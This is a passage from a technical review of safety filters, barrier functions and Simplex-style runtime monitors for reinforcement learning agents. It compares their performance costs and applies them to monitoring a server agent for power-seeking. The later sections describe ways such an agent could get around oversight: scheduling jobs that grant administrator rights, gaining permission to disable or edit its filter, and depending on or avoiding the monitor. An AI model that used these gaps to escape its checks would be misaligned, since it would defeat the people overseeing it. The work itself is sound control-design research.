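| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Barrier with κ = 1 | Barrier with κ = 4 | Least restrictive filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 136 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 15 m | 86 | +0.4 | +2 | +2 |
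| 10 m | 36 | −2.75 | +2 | +2 |
| 8 m | 16 | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| 6.4 m | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

All three filters prevent the crash. But with κ = 1, the car is already braking firmly at 10 metres, although it needs only 6.4 metres to stop. The mechanism prevents the car from accelerating there even though the rule allows it, which is what the first section called a conservatism cost.

Computers issue commands at intervals, so many filters use a discrete-time version of the condition, in which $h$ may lose at most a fixed fraction of its value per step. If the fraction is 100%, the condition requires only that the next state be in the safe set. If $h$ also describes the maximal safe set, the result is the least restrictive filter.

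### A guarantee relative to the best safe policy

Oh and colleagues start from an MDP with a forbidden set that the agent must avoid with probability 1. This is stricter than the constrained MDPs of the previous section, which cap an average. Let $\Omega^*$ be the maximal safe set. In a state $s$ in $\Omega^*$, the safe actions $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ are those after which every possible next state stays in $\Omega^*$. A *perfect filter* $\phi$ turns each proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$. It always outputs a safe action and leaves a proposal unchanged if it is already safe.

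The *filtered MDP* treats this filter as part of the environment. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a))$$

The agent can propose anything in this environment, but only safe actions ever take effect. (The alternative, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes it, is to make the safeguard part of the policy, so that training searches only among safe policies.)

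The theorem assumes that $\Omega^*$ is closed and contains at least one state, that every training episode starts inside it, and that rewards are bounded. Transition probabilities and rewards must not change over time, and a perfect filter must exist and stay fixed. There is also a technical condition about measurability. Under these assumptions Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

1. The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses and however bad its proposals are.
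2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. If a policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter in the real environment gives a return within ε of the best safe policy.

The safety claim follows by induction, because the agent starts inside the safe set and every executed action keeps it there. The filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP with bounded rewards, so existing proofs establish the convergence claim as long as their other conditions, such as enough exploration, also hold.

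The optimality claim takes a little more work. The best achievable value in the filtered MDP satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\right] \right\}$$

As $a$ runs over all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs over exactly the safe ones. It never outputs an unsafe action, and it reaches every safe action because it leaves those alone. The equation is therefore the same as

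$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right] \right\}$$

which is the Bellman equation for the best safe policy. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, and the two best values must be equal. Finally, a policy that runs through the filter in the real environment meets the same states and rewards as it did in the filtered MDP, so any shortfall of ε carries over unchanged.

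The theorem measures performance against the best *safe* policy, whose return is $V^*_{\text{rule}}$ in the notation of the first section. It shows that $V^*_{\text{mechanism}} = V^*_{\text{rule}}$, so the conservatism cost is zero, and that the learning cost shrinks to zero as training approaches the optimum. It does not include the constraint cost, $V^* - V^*_{\text{rule}}$. Suppose the server agent can repair a report only by using the administrator's password. A perfect filter against this reduces the agent's success rate to zero, and the theorem still holds, because the best safe policy fails too. Oh and colleagues' claim that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent" is therefore true of the cost of filtering but not of the cost of the rule.

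The result is also only asymptotic. The algorithms cited as examples have convergence proofs under idealised conditions, such as a table with a separate entry for every state and action. A neural network trained for a limited time has no such guarantee, so even a perfect filter can impair its learning.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. They used the benchmark's Car robot, which has two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle and again had to avoid crossing a wall.

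Nobody can compute the maximal safe set exactly for a robot like this. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method stops being practical above six continuous state dimensions, and the Car's observations have 40 dimensions in Circle and 72 in Goal. So they trained a separate safety policy to avoid the obstacles and built two filters from it. The value-based filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the situation is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car reaches a state where it can safely stop.

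Both filters were applied to an agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two baselines were SAC without a filter and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits violations on average. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. In Goal, both filtered agents matched unfiltered SAC's final return, while CPO was well behind and caught up only after much longer training. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more than all the others, and CPO still earned less when it converged. Oh et al. suggest that this filter sped up learning because the agent spent its time on useful driving instead of hitting the wall.

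This is good evidence that a filter need not hold learning back. It is much weaker evidence about capability cost, because the unfiltered SAC agent also had a strong incentive to avoid the wall. Its episode ended at the first violation, so it lost all the reward it could still have earned. The experiment therefore compared several ways of obeying the same rule. Measuring the capability cost would also require an agent that can cross the wall without penalty.

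Staying safe probably reduced performance little in either task, because the circle lies inside the wall and the shortest path to the goal often misses the pillars. The safety policy also had 2 million training steps of its own, 20 times the budget for the Goal task, although one safety policy can serve many tasks with the same robot and obstacles. CPO used layers of 64 units while SAC used 256, which may partly explain CPO's poor results.

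### A task where the rule conflicts with the reward

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides what the Safety Gymnasium experiment lacks. One of its test problems resembles the car-and-wall example. A point with limited acceleration must keep its position between −1 and 1, while its reward is highest at −2 and 2. The paper also tests the best safe controller, which could be derived analytically because the problem is simple. Most of the other controllers in the table learned with PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The crude barrier ignores the limit on acceleration. Rewards are never positive, so a return closer to zero is better.

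| Controller | Return | Runs without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO trained through a crude barrier with a loose setting | −187.5 | 0% |
| Best safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| PPO trained through an exact barrier | −219.4 | 100% |
| FAITH (learned filter, policy trained through it) | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH without training the policy through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| PPO trained through the crude barrier with a cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |

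The agent behind the exact barrier did as well as the best safe controller, as the theorem predicts. But the policy in the top row, which broke the rule in every run, earned 31.9 more than either. The best unrestricted policy must earn at least as much as that one, so the constraint cost is at least 31.9, and better filters can't reduce it. The cautious crude barrier added about 22 more, mostly conservatism cost. The agent whose policy wasn't trained through the filter earned about 10 less than FAITH. This difference is a learning cost, though the comparison isn't perfectly clean because that agent was also slightly less safe.

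Zhang and colleagues also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot that had to stay out of a protected region, and the loss in return varied by task. When the robot only had to walk nearby, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return and raised the share of safe runs from 80% to 99.95%. When something also pushed the robot, FAITH kept only 65% of the return, because the robot learned to fall away from the region when it couldn't both keep its balance and stay out. The share of safe runs in that task rose from 22% to 85%.

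### How real filters lose performance

The most common problem is a safe set that is too small. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an object with limited thrust that must keep both its position and its speed between −1 and 1. A standard method finds an ellipse of states that the object can always stay inside. The ellipse covers only about three quarters of the area of the maximal safe set, so a filter based on it rules out about a quarter of the safe states. This example has two dimensions, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the gap can be far larger in complex systems. The rollout-based filter simulates a fallback manoeuvre, so the safe set doesn't have to be described in advance, but the filter treats a state as safe only if that manoeuvre works from there. If the fallback only brakes, the filter will reject situations in which the car could have swerved to safety.

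Allowing for model error shrinks the set further. If the engineers in the car example aren't sure of the brakes and assume 4 m/s² instead of 5, the stopping distance at 8 m/s grows from 6.4 to 8 metres. If they assume 5 and the brakes deliver only 4, the filter intervenes too late and the car hits the wall.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested a safety filter on a small drone, both in simulation and in reality. In simulation, the filter's model error never exceeded 0.0205 per step. On the real drone the largest error was 0.1267, but they attributed it to outliers and designed the filter for errors up to 0.0515. The filter was more conservative than in simulation, and its formal guarantee still didn't cover the largest errors they had seen.

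In one experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight while staying in a region 5% smaller than the figure, so it could not follow the path perfectly without leaving the region. The highest possible return was 250. A policy trained without a safety filter earned 222.1 when it flew without one and 200.2 with the filter on. A policy trained with the filter earned 214.1 with it on, recovering about 14 of the 22 points lost. On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a possible 375.

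With the filter switched off, the filter-trained policy's return fell to 31.2. Using this result as the unrestricted baseline would make the filter appear to improve the drone's return by 183. This shows how misleading it can be to use an agent trained behind a limit as the unrestricted baseline, a problem described in the first section.

Part of the loss comes from *chattering*, where the controller repeatedly heads for the edge of the safe set and the filter pushes it back. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, a drone behind a standard filter swung back and forth by an average of 16.3 cm near the boundary. When the filter instead minimised its corrections over the next ten steps, the swing fell to 3.6 cm. Chattering can threaten safety as well as performance, because the filter's model may be inaccurate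 when commands change so rapidly.

A safety filter that chooses the safe action nearest to the one the agent proposed can lead to a state that needs a much bigger correction later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to estimate future corrections and let the filter take them into account, while keeping the barrier condition as a hard constraint. In a simulated obstacle course, this roughly halved the total correction over 100 starting conditions. However, a smaller correction doesn't always mean a higher return.

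One might hope that a filter which changes little also costs little. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound of this kind on the return that a policy loses when it runs behind the filter:

$$\text{return lost} \le \frac{\gamma G}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2D}$$

Here $D$ limits how far the filter shifts the policy's action probabilities in any state, and $G$ is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual behaviour. The bound is too loose to be useful for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, $G = 1$ and a small shift of $D = 0.01$, it allows a loss of 1,400, but an agent that earns at most 1 per step can't collect more than 100 in total.

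A barrier can also stop a machine from reaching its goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, studied quadratic programs that combine a barrier, as a hard constraint, with a softer requirement to move towards a goal. The program measures progress with a function $V$ that is zero at the goal and should keep falling. In their example the goal is at (0, 0), a round obstacle of radius 1.5 sits at (0, 3), and $V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2$. A robot that arrives from above can get stuck at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), where $V$ is about 10.1. The obstacle blocks the way down, and sliding half a unit sideways along its edge raises $V$ to about 10.5, so the program pulls the robot back. The robot stays safe but never reaches the goal, even though there is a clear path around the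 obstacle.

Reis and colleagues fix this by letting the program rotate $V$ as the robot nears the obstacle, which removes the resting points on the edge. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) presents another modified program that removes every unwanted resting point that is not on the edge and some that are. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies robots that circle forever or drift away without limit.

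A filter that only corrects a controller's commands can stall a machine in the same way if the controller keeps steering straight at the obstacle. With a perfect filter, neither stalling nor chattering results from excess conservatism, because the filter would accept a command to go around the obstacle. Unlike a controller designed without regard to the filter, an agent trained with the filter in place can learn to give that command.

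### Power as a forbidden set

Oh and colleagues' proof applies to any environment that meets its assumptions, not only those with walls or pillars, once someone has defined exactly which states are forbidden. For the Car, a one-line function defined them, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 2 centimetres. A function like this, which is negative in the forbidden states, is called a *margin function*, and there is no agreed margin function for power.

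The simplest candidate is a list of permissions that forbids every state in which the server agent holds administrator rights. The maximal safe set then includes states in which the agent knows the administrator's password, because it can still refrain from using it. A least restrictive filter would let the agent open the file containing the password and block only the login. A car is already in an unsafe state when it is moving too fast to avoid a wall. The closest equivalent on a server is a process that the agent starts and can't stop, such as a scheduled job that will give it administrator rights at midnight. A filter that checked only current permissions would let the agent schedule that job.

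The control theory therefore carries over quite well to a short list of permissions on a well-understood system. A good filter can bring the conservatism cost close to zero, leaving the constraint cost, which ranged from 0% to 100% of the return in the previous section.

The requirement of probability 1 can be impossible to meet even here. If a human administrator might grant the agent rights by mistake at any moment, whatever the agent does, then no state is safe, so the maximal safe set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. Designers could leave such accidents out of the model or forbid only the rights that nobody authorised. The second choice fits the definition of power-seeking better, but the filter must then check who approved each right and whether the approval was genuine. An agent that got its approval by giving a misleading reason would pass a filter that checked only for a signature.

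A more general approach would forbid every state whose power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, exceeds some threshold. In the previous section's example, a threshold of 0.6 would allow shutdown and forbid any state with two places to settle. It would forbid both a choice between two harmless folders and a choice between two ways of controlling the server, because the measure ignores how the options affect anyone else. Computing the measure would also require finding the best return for a huge number of possible goals, from every state of a system that includes the company's staff. Tarsney also proved that no single ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices in every case, which is another reason to doubt that a single number is enough.

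Finally, a filter doesn't train an agent to stop proposing forbidden actions. In the filtered MDP, proposing a forbidden action yields the same return as proposing the safe action that replaces it, so an optimal policy may keep proposing the forbidden one forever. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each correction. With a penalty ten times the one that gave the best return, the simulated drone's return was 210.7 whether the filter was on or off, 3.4 less than that of the best filtered policy. It still broke some constraints with the filter off. The drone can't alter its own filter, but a software agent with enough permissions might be able to. A forbidden set for power-seeking would therefore have to include every state in which the agent can change the filter's rules.

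## Runtime monitors that switch to a verified fallback

A safety filter corrects one action at a time and leaves the agent in charge, but a runtime monitor can also hand control to a simpler controller until the danger has passed. The loss of capability is then easier to estimate, because it depends mostly on how long the simpler controller runs and how badly it does the job.

### The Simplex architecture

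The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, with a fallback controller that is simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the system's state, and a decision module chooses which controller acts.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, apply this design to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. In their final test a neural network steers, and the fallback is a simple path-following rule. Before the robot drives, the engineers work out the fallback's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it can bring the robot back to the path without ever straying more than a metre. The decision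 module then runs every 0.05 seconds:

1. The neural network proposes an action, and the module predicts the state that would result.
2. If that state is in the region, the action goes through.
3. If not, the fallback takes over immediately. The robot is still in the region, because the previous check kept it there, so the fallback can recover.
4. The fallback stays in control until the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path. The neural network then takes over again.

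The fallback returns control when $V(x) \le \alpha c$, where $V(x)$ measures how far the state $x$ is from perfect path-following, $c$ is the value of $V$ at the edge of the smaller region, and $\alpha$ is a number below 1. Because the fallback takes over near the edge of the larger region and returns control only deep inside the smaller one, the two controllers don't alternate rapidly.

The safety proof covers the fallback and the decision module but not the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof, which would be very useful for AI agents whose underlying model changes every few months. They also write that this approach lets designers "sidestep the common trade-off between performance and safety". That is true of design, since the advanced controller doesn't have to be simple enough to verify,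 but the running system still performs worse whenever the fallback is in control.

Like the rollout-based filter in the previous section, a Simplex monitor restricts the agent more than safety requires, because it classifies a state as safe only if one particular fallback can recover from it.

### Precomputed sets and simulated fallbacks

To check whether a state is recoverable, an *explicit* monitor looks it up in a set that engineers computed beforehand. An *implicit* monitor simulates the fallback instead, as the rollout-based filter does. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) used an implicit monitor to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The monitor simulates one step of the agent's action and up to 100 steps of the fallback.

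Explicit monitors are fast once prepared. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes of computing to certify each version of their fallback, but afterwards the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Implicit monitors don't need this preparation but have to finish a simulation before every action.

### Checking the fallback at runtime

Verifying a fallback in advance is hard when the system is nonlinear, and there is no general method for it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. Their fallback can be a neural network and can make mistakes. At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the fallback produces a backup plan that begins with that command. The decision module simulates the plan. If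 the plan would keep the system safe forever, the module stores it and executes the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command of the stored plan.

The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a plan that is safe forever, and the module only replaces it with another such plan, so every command the system executes is safe. The proof assumes a safe initial plan and an accurate model, but nothing about either controller.

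A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about interference. The advanced controller's command goes through at every step if the controller proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Like the perfect filter in the previous section, such a monitor loses no capability to conservatism, but few real fallbacks will always find a safe plan when one exists.

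The tests used simulated robots that started on a circle and moved to the opposite side. At step 11 of the seven-robot test, the fallback produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it and used the stored plan, which kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module overrode the advanced controller ten times. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum of 1.7.

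In the second case study, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft flew straight at each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks, designed mainly for pairs of aircraft, that issue turn commands to avoid collisions. The table compares using these networks directly with using them inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
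| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The four-aircraft case is the best evidence of how the monitor affects performance, because both systems were safe. The networks alone pushed the aircraft far off their routes, while Black-Box Simplex changed the routes only as much as the limit required. Mehmood and colleagues reported the detours as distances and did not convert the difference into time or fuel saved.

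### Estimating the cost of a fallback

A simple estimate of that kind needs only a few quantities. Suppose a system earns $r_A$ per unit of time under its advanced controller and $r_F$ under its fallback. The monitor keeps it in fallback for a fraction $f$ of the time and intervenes $n$ times per unit of time, and each intervention loses a further $s$, for example because the machine has to slow down and speed up again. Over a period $T$, the system without the monitor earns $r_A T$. With the monitor it earns

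$$(1-f)\,r_A T + f\,r_F T - n s T$$

Subtracting and dividing by $T$ gives the capability cost per unit of time:

$$C = f\,(r_A - r_F) + n s$$

Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1.5 metres per second under its neural network and 1.0 under its fallback. The monitor intervenes once a minute for 2.8 seconds, so $f$ is about 0.047, and each intervention loses another 0.6 metres. The robot's average speed falls by 0.047 × 0.5 + 0.6/60, or about 0.033 metres per second, which is 2.2%. If the fallback stopped the robot for those 2.8 seconds instead, its average speed would fall by about 0.08 metres per second, or 5.3%.

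The estimate can mislead if $r_A$ is the advanced controller's average rate. It should be what that controller would have earned while the fallback was in control, and those moments aren't typical. A monitor against power-seeking intervenes just when the server agent is about to use the administrator's password, which may be when the agent stands to gain most. In that case, the average rate understates the cost. For a robot that is about to drive into a wall, the average rate overstates the cost, and the true cost may be negative.

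An agent can also learn to avoid states where the monitor would intervene, and may take a long detour to do so. The fraction $f$ then falls to zero while the performance loss remains, so a low intervention rate doesn't prove that a monitor has little effect on performance.

### Spending less time in fallback

Jäger and colleagues try to lower $f$ by enlarging the certified region. A region that must be safe for every possible bend in the path is small, because a robot drifting left can recover on some bends but not on others. So they compute a separate region for each range of bends, and while driving, the module uses only the regions for the bends just ahead. They also combine two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that recovers sooner.

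A simulated test reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds and was repeated 1,000 times per setup. The robot never strayed more than a metre from the path.

| Fallback | Mean distance from the path at the switch | Mean time in fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.406 m | 2.82 s |
| Fast | 0.392 m | 2.34 s |
| Slow, then fast | 0.439 m | 2.46 s |

With both fallbacks, the advanced controller could drift about 8% further than with the slow one alone before losing control, and the average recovery was about 13% shorter. (The robot in the first row also drove more slowly throughout, so the comparison is a little uneven.)

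These results came from a simulator that used the same equations as the proof. On the real robot, predicting one step ahead was far from enough, and the robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. It stayed within a metre in every setup only when the module looked 15 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead. Looking further ahead makes the module switch sooner, which removes some of the extra room that the larger region provides. In a final test on an urban track, with a neural network steering and a 12-step prediction, the monitor intervened about once per run in three runs, apart from some false activations at the start and end. The longest intervention lasted 1.05 seconds. Jäger and colleagues don't report how much the journeys slowed down, but the loss was probably small because the robot spent so little time in fallback.

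### 880 agents trained with and without monitors

An agent that trains with a monitor running may learn different behaviour from one that trains without it. Hamilton and colleagues ran the main controlled study of this effect. They had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning from the original code and found unfair comparisons. Some studies gave only the safe agents an easier range of starting positions. Some made the ordinary agents learn how to continue after a crash that no real vehicle would survive, and some tuned the safe method's settings but left the ordinary method at its defaults. When they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also criticise studies that report a single random seed, because reinforcement learning results vary so much by chance.

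The three simulated tasks in their own study were the pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforces speed limits, including one that becomes stricter as the spacecraft gets closer.

There were four types of monitor. Two switch to a fallback in the Simplex manner, one with an explicit safe set and one with an implicit one. The other two are barrier filters like those in the previous section, again explicit and implicit. The pendulum used only the implicit switching monitor. The agents trained in five configurations:

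- without a monitor;
- without a monitor, but with a penalty for breaking the safety rules;
- with a monitor and no penalty;
- with a monitor and a penalty each time it intervened;
- with a monitor and *corrected actions*, where the training data records the monitor's action in place of the one the agent proposed.

Hamilton and colleagues trained each configuration with both PPO, which learns only from what its current policy does, and SAC, which also reuses older experience and explores more. The pendulum had no version with a penalty but no monitor, which left 88 combinations. They trained each combination with ten random seeds, producing 880 agents, and tested every trained agent 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

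The pendulum task was easy, and nearly all agents scored between 983 and 988 out of 1,000, with or without the monitor. The exception was PPO with corrected actions, which scored 851 with the monitor and 307 without it.

The docking task was harder. The table shows the PPO agents trained with penalties. Each cell gives the average return and, in brackets, the share of successful dockings. A clean docking earns roughly 2 to 2.6. Every step above the maximum speed subtracts at least 0.1, so an agent can dock successfully and still have a very negative return.

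| Task and monitor | Trained and tested without the monitor | Trained and tested with the monitor | Trained with the monitor, tested without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D, explicit switching | 1.74 (68%) | 2.08 (88%) | 2.06 (89%) |
| 2D, implicit switching | 2.14 (93%) | 1.82 (73%) | −17.99 (46%) |
| 2D, explicit barrier | 1.71 (69%) | 1.83 (93%) | −15.31 (80%) |
| 2D, implicit barrier | 1.89 (76%) | 1.99 (95%) | −15.88 (77%) |
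| 3D, explicit switching | 2.02 (89%) | 2.09 (94%) | 2.09 (93%) |
| 3D, implicit switching | 1.91 (79%) | 2.04 (89%) | 2.07 (92%) |
| 3D, explicit barrier | 1.98 (89%) | 1.96 (89%) | 1.54 (89%) |
| 3D, implicit barrier | 1.83 (80%) | −10.48 (3%) | −24.49 (0%) |

In six of the eight rows, the agents that trained and flew with the monitor docked at least as often as those that never had one. But the four 2D entries in the first column range from 68% to 93%, even though those agents all had the same training recipe and never had a monitor. Differences of 10 or 20 points between columns are therefore weak evidence.

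Adding the monitor at test time to agents that trained with a penalty and no monitor gives a cleaner measure of how much it reduces performance. In seven of the eight combinations, the agents' success rate changed by less than 3 percentage points. In the eighth, the implicit barrier in three dimensions, it fell from 80% to 3% because the monitor overrode the agent at every step. A badly designed monitor can thus take away nearly all of an agent's competence, even when another monitor can enforce much the same rules with little effect on performance.

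The agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty did much worse, docking in only 20% to 47% of the 2D tests and 23% to 28% of the 3D tests. Compared with this baseline, the restrictions improved capability, probably because a spacecraft has to slow down to dock, so the speed limits guide the agent towards success. A ban on administrator rights does not help the server agent repair a report in this way.

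The main finding is that agents can come to depend on the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success drop significantly when they switch the monitor off. In two dimensions, the clearest case is the group trained with the implicit switching monitor and no penalty, which had a return of 2.02 and docked 92% of the time with the monitor, but −22.39 and 34% without it. Dependence varied with the random seed and was less likely when the agent was penalized for interventions. The explicit switching monitor produced the most consistent agents. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that because switching monitors don't intervene until the last moment, the agent sees more varied situations than one that a barrier repeatedly steers away from the safety boundary.

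PPO agents trained with corrected actions docked in at most 3% of tests. SAC agents rarely docked in any configuration, which Hamilton and colleagues partly attribute to reward values chosen for PPO. Overall, they found that training worked best without a monitor but with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. If the agent also had to stay safe during training, a monitor with a penalty for interventions was best.

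Dependence on the monitor doesn't reduce performance as long as the monitor stays on. It matters for power-seeking because, as the previous section noted, a software agent might gain the permissions to switch its monitor off.

### When removing the shield makes an agent worse

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benefit from training with a monitor. Its agents balance a machine and decide how long to wait before the next control update. Longer waits save computation and communication, so the average wait is the paper's main measure of performance. The monitor, called a shield, predicts the next state and hands control to a standard linear controller if the machine would tilt too far.

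Haroon and colleagues then trained agents without the shield. The average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The shielded agents' waits were 1.27 to 1.84 times as long. They argue that the shield lets an agent commit to long waits during training without guarding against disaster. However, they removed the penalty for interventions along with the shield, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

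A comparison with a softer method partly supports the argument. When a penalty based on the same safety test replaced the shield, waits were 21% to 52% shorter, and the agent broke the safety limit in up to 35% of cases on the two-dimensional drone. The shield's advantage disappeared in tests that used SAC on a more complex drone that moves in three dimensions. Removing the shield there barely changed the average wait (about 0.310 seconds without it, 0.302 with it), although the drone tilted about twice as much. The penalty method also did as well as the shield on this drone, with no violations.

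So a shield can recover some of what an unrestricted agent fails to learn, though how much depends on the algorithm and the task. As in docking, following the rule mostly helps achieve the goal, because a machine that tips over breaks the rule and fails the task. The result is therefore poor evidence about rules that forbid something useful.

### Monitors that watch the whole mission

The monitors in the experiments so far watched for crashes, excessive speed or instability. Gaining power is usually less visible, because each step can be harmless by itself. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies a similar problem in simulated driving, where a car has to pass certain checkpoints, keep out of restricted regions and reach its goal within its fuel budget. Tsai and Hariri made the planner faulty, so it sometimes gave orders that were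 safe on the road but ruined the mission.

A Simplex monitor that watched only for road dangers detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of missions, the same as with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri's monitor simulates each order several steps ahead and also covers checkpoints, restricted regions and fuel. The car completed 73% of missions with this monitor, and the share of runs that entered a restricted region fell from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test with a neural network as the planner, success rose from 28% to 75%.

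The baseline was a planner with deliberate faults, so the gain of 29 points doesn't measure how much the monitor would reduce a good planner's performance. In runs without injected faults, the monitor wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable orders when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. Mission success in these runs varied between 67% and 100%, but the paper gives no figure for the same runs without a monitor.

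The equivalent for a server agent would be the first section's monitor of accumulated rights, extended to predict which rights the agent would gain by following its current plan. Much of the method applies here too, because a restricted region on a map and a restricted set of permissions are both conditions on future states. But it is harder to predict what a command will do on a server than where a car will be in four steps.

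The remaining failures were partly due to the fallback. In all 30 failed missions, the monitor had triggered the fallback, but slowing down and keeping to the lane wasn't enough to save the mission. In 24 of them, the car also ended up in a dangerous situation. In only 9 had the monitor missed the mission fault or noticed it late.

### What a software agent can fall back to

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a verified fallback as a controller whose capability is deliberately limited so that engineers can analyse it. It must have proven safety properties over a defined range of conditions, but it doesn't have to be able to finish the task. The paper's examples include emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed.

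The proof also has to match how the fallback actually runs. Haroon and colleagues' fallback for a three-dimensional drone is stable if it updates continuously. In their linear model, however, it is unstable with a wait of 0.04 seconds between updates, the shortest they allowed, so their formal guarantee doesn't apply there. Mehmood and colleagues note that the advanced controller might freeze or crash, so the monitor needs time limits and preferably its own hardware.

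The fallback must also bring the system to a state it can safely stay in. A car can park at the side of the road and a drone can land. An F-16 can't stop in mid-air, so Mehmood and colleagues' initial backup plan has the planes fly in separate circles that never cross.

The obvious fallback for a software agent is to suspend it and alert a human. This is safe if the agent was only reading files. But suppose the server agent is moving the company's reports to a new database and has deleted the old tables before filling the new ones. If the monitor suspends it then, every report fails until someone finishes the move. Suspending the agent also doesn't stop any scheduled job it has already created.

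The cost estimate shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agent produces work worth 1 unit per hour, and the monitor suspends it for 2 hours out of every 40 while it waits for a human. If nothing else goes wrong, $r_F$ is 0 and the cost is 5%. With the same monitor and error rate, if each suspension also leaves the reports broken, at a loss of 4 units per hour, $r_F$ is −4 and the cost is 0.05 × 5, or 25%.

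Undoing the agent's recent changes is often better than freezing them. Databases already support this through transactions, which either complete a group of changes or cancel all of them. But a script that restores deleted tables or removes an unauthorised account may need administrator rights. Engineers would have to verify that script and keep the agent from editing or calling it, or the fallback would become another way to gain power. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email that a customer has already read or giving a password to an outside contact.

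Black-Box Simplex suggests a stricter rule, under which the agent may take a step only if there is a tested plan for reaching a safe condition afterwards. The decision module could test the plan on a copy of the server. Steps that can't be undone would need human approval in advance. Waiting for approval would slow down an agent that sends many emails but hardly affect one that edits files with a full version history. The test could be wrong because the copy may leave out outside services and other users. Jäger and colleagues' robot had the same weakness. It stayed within the limit in simulation but missed it by metres on the ground.

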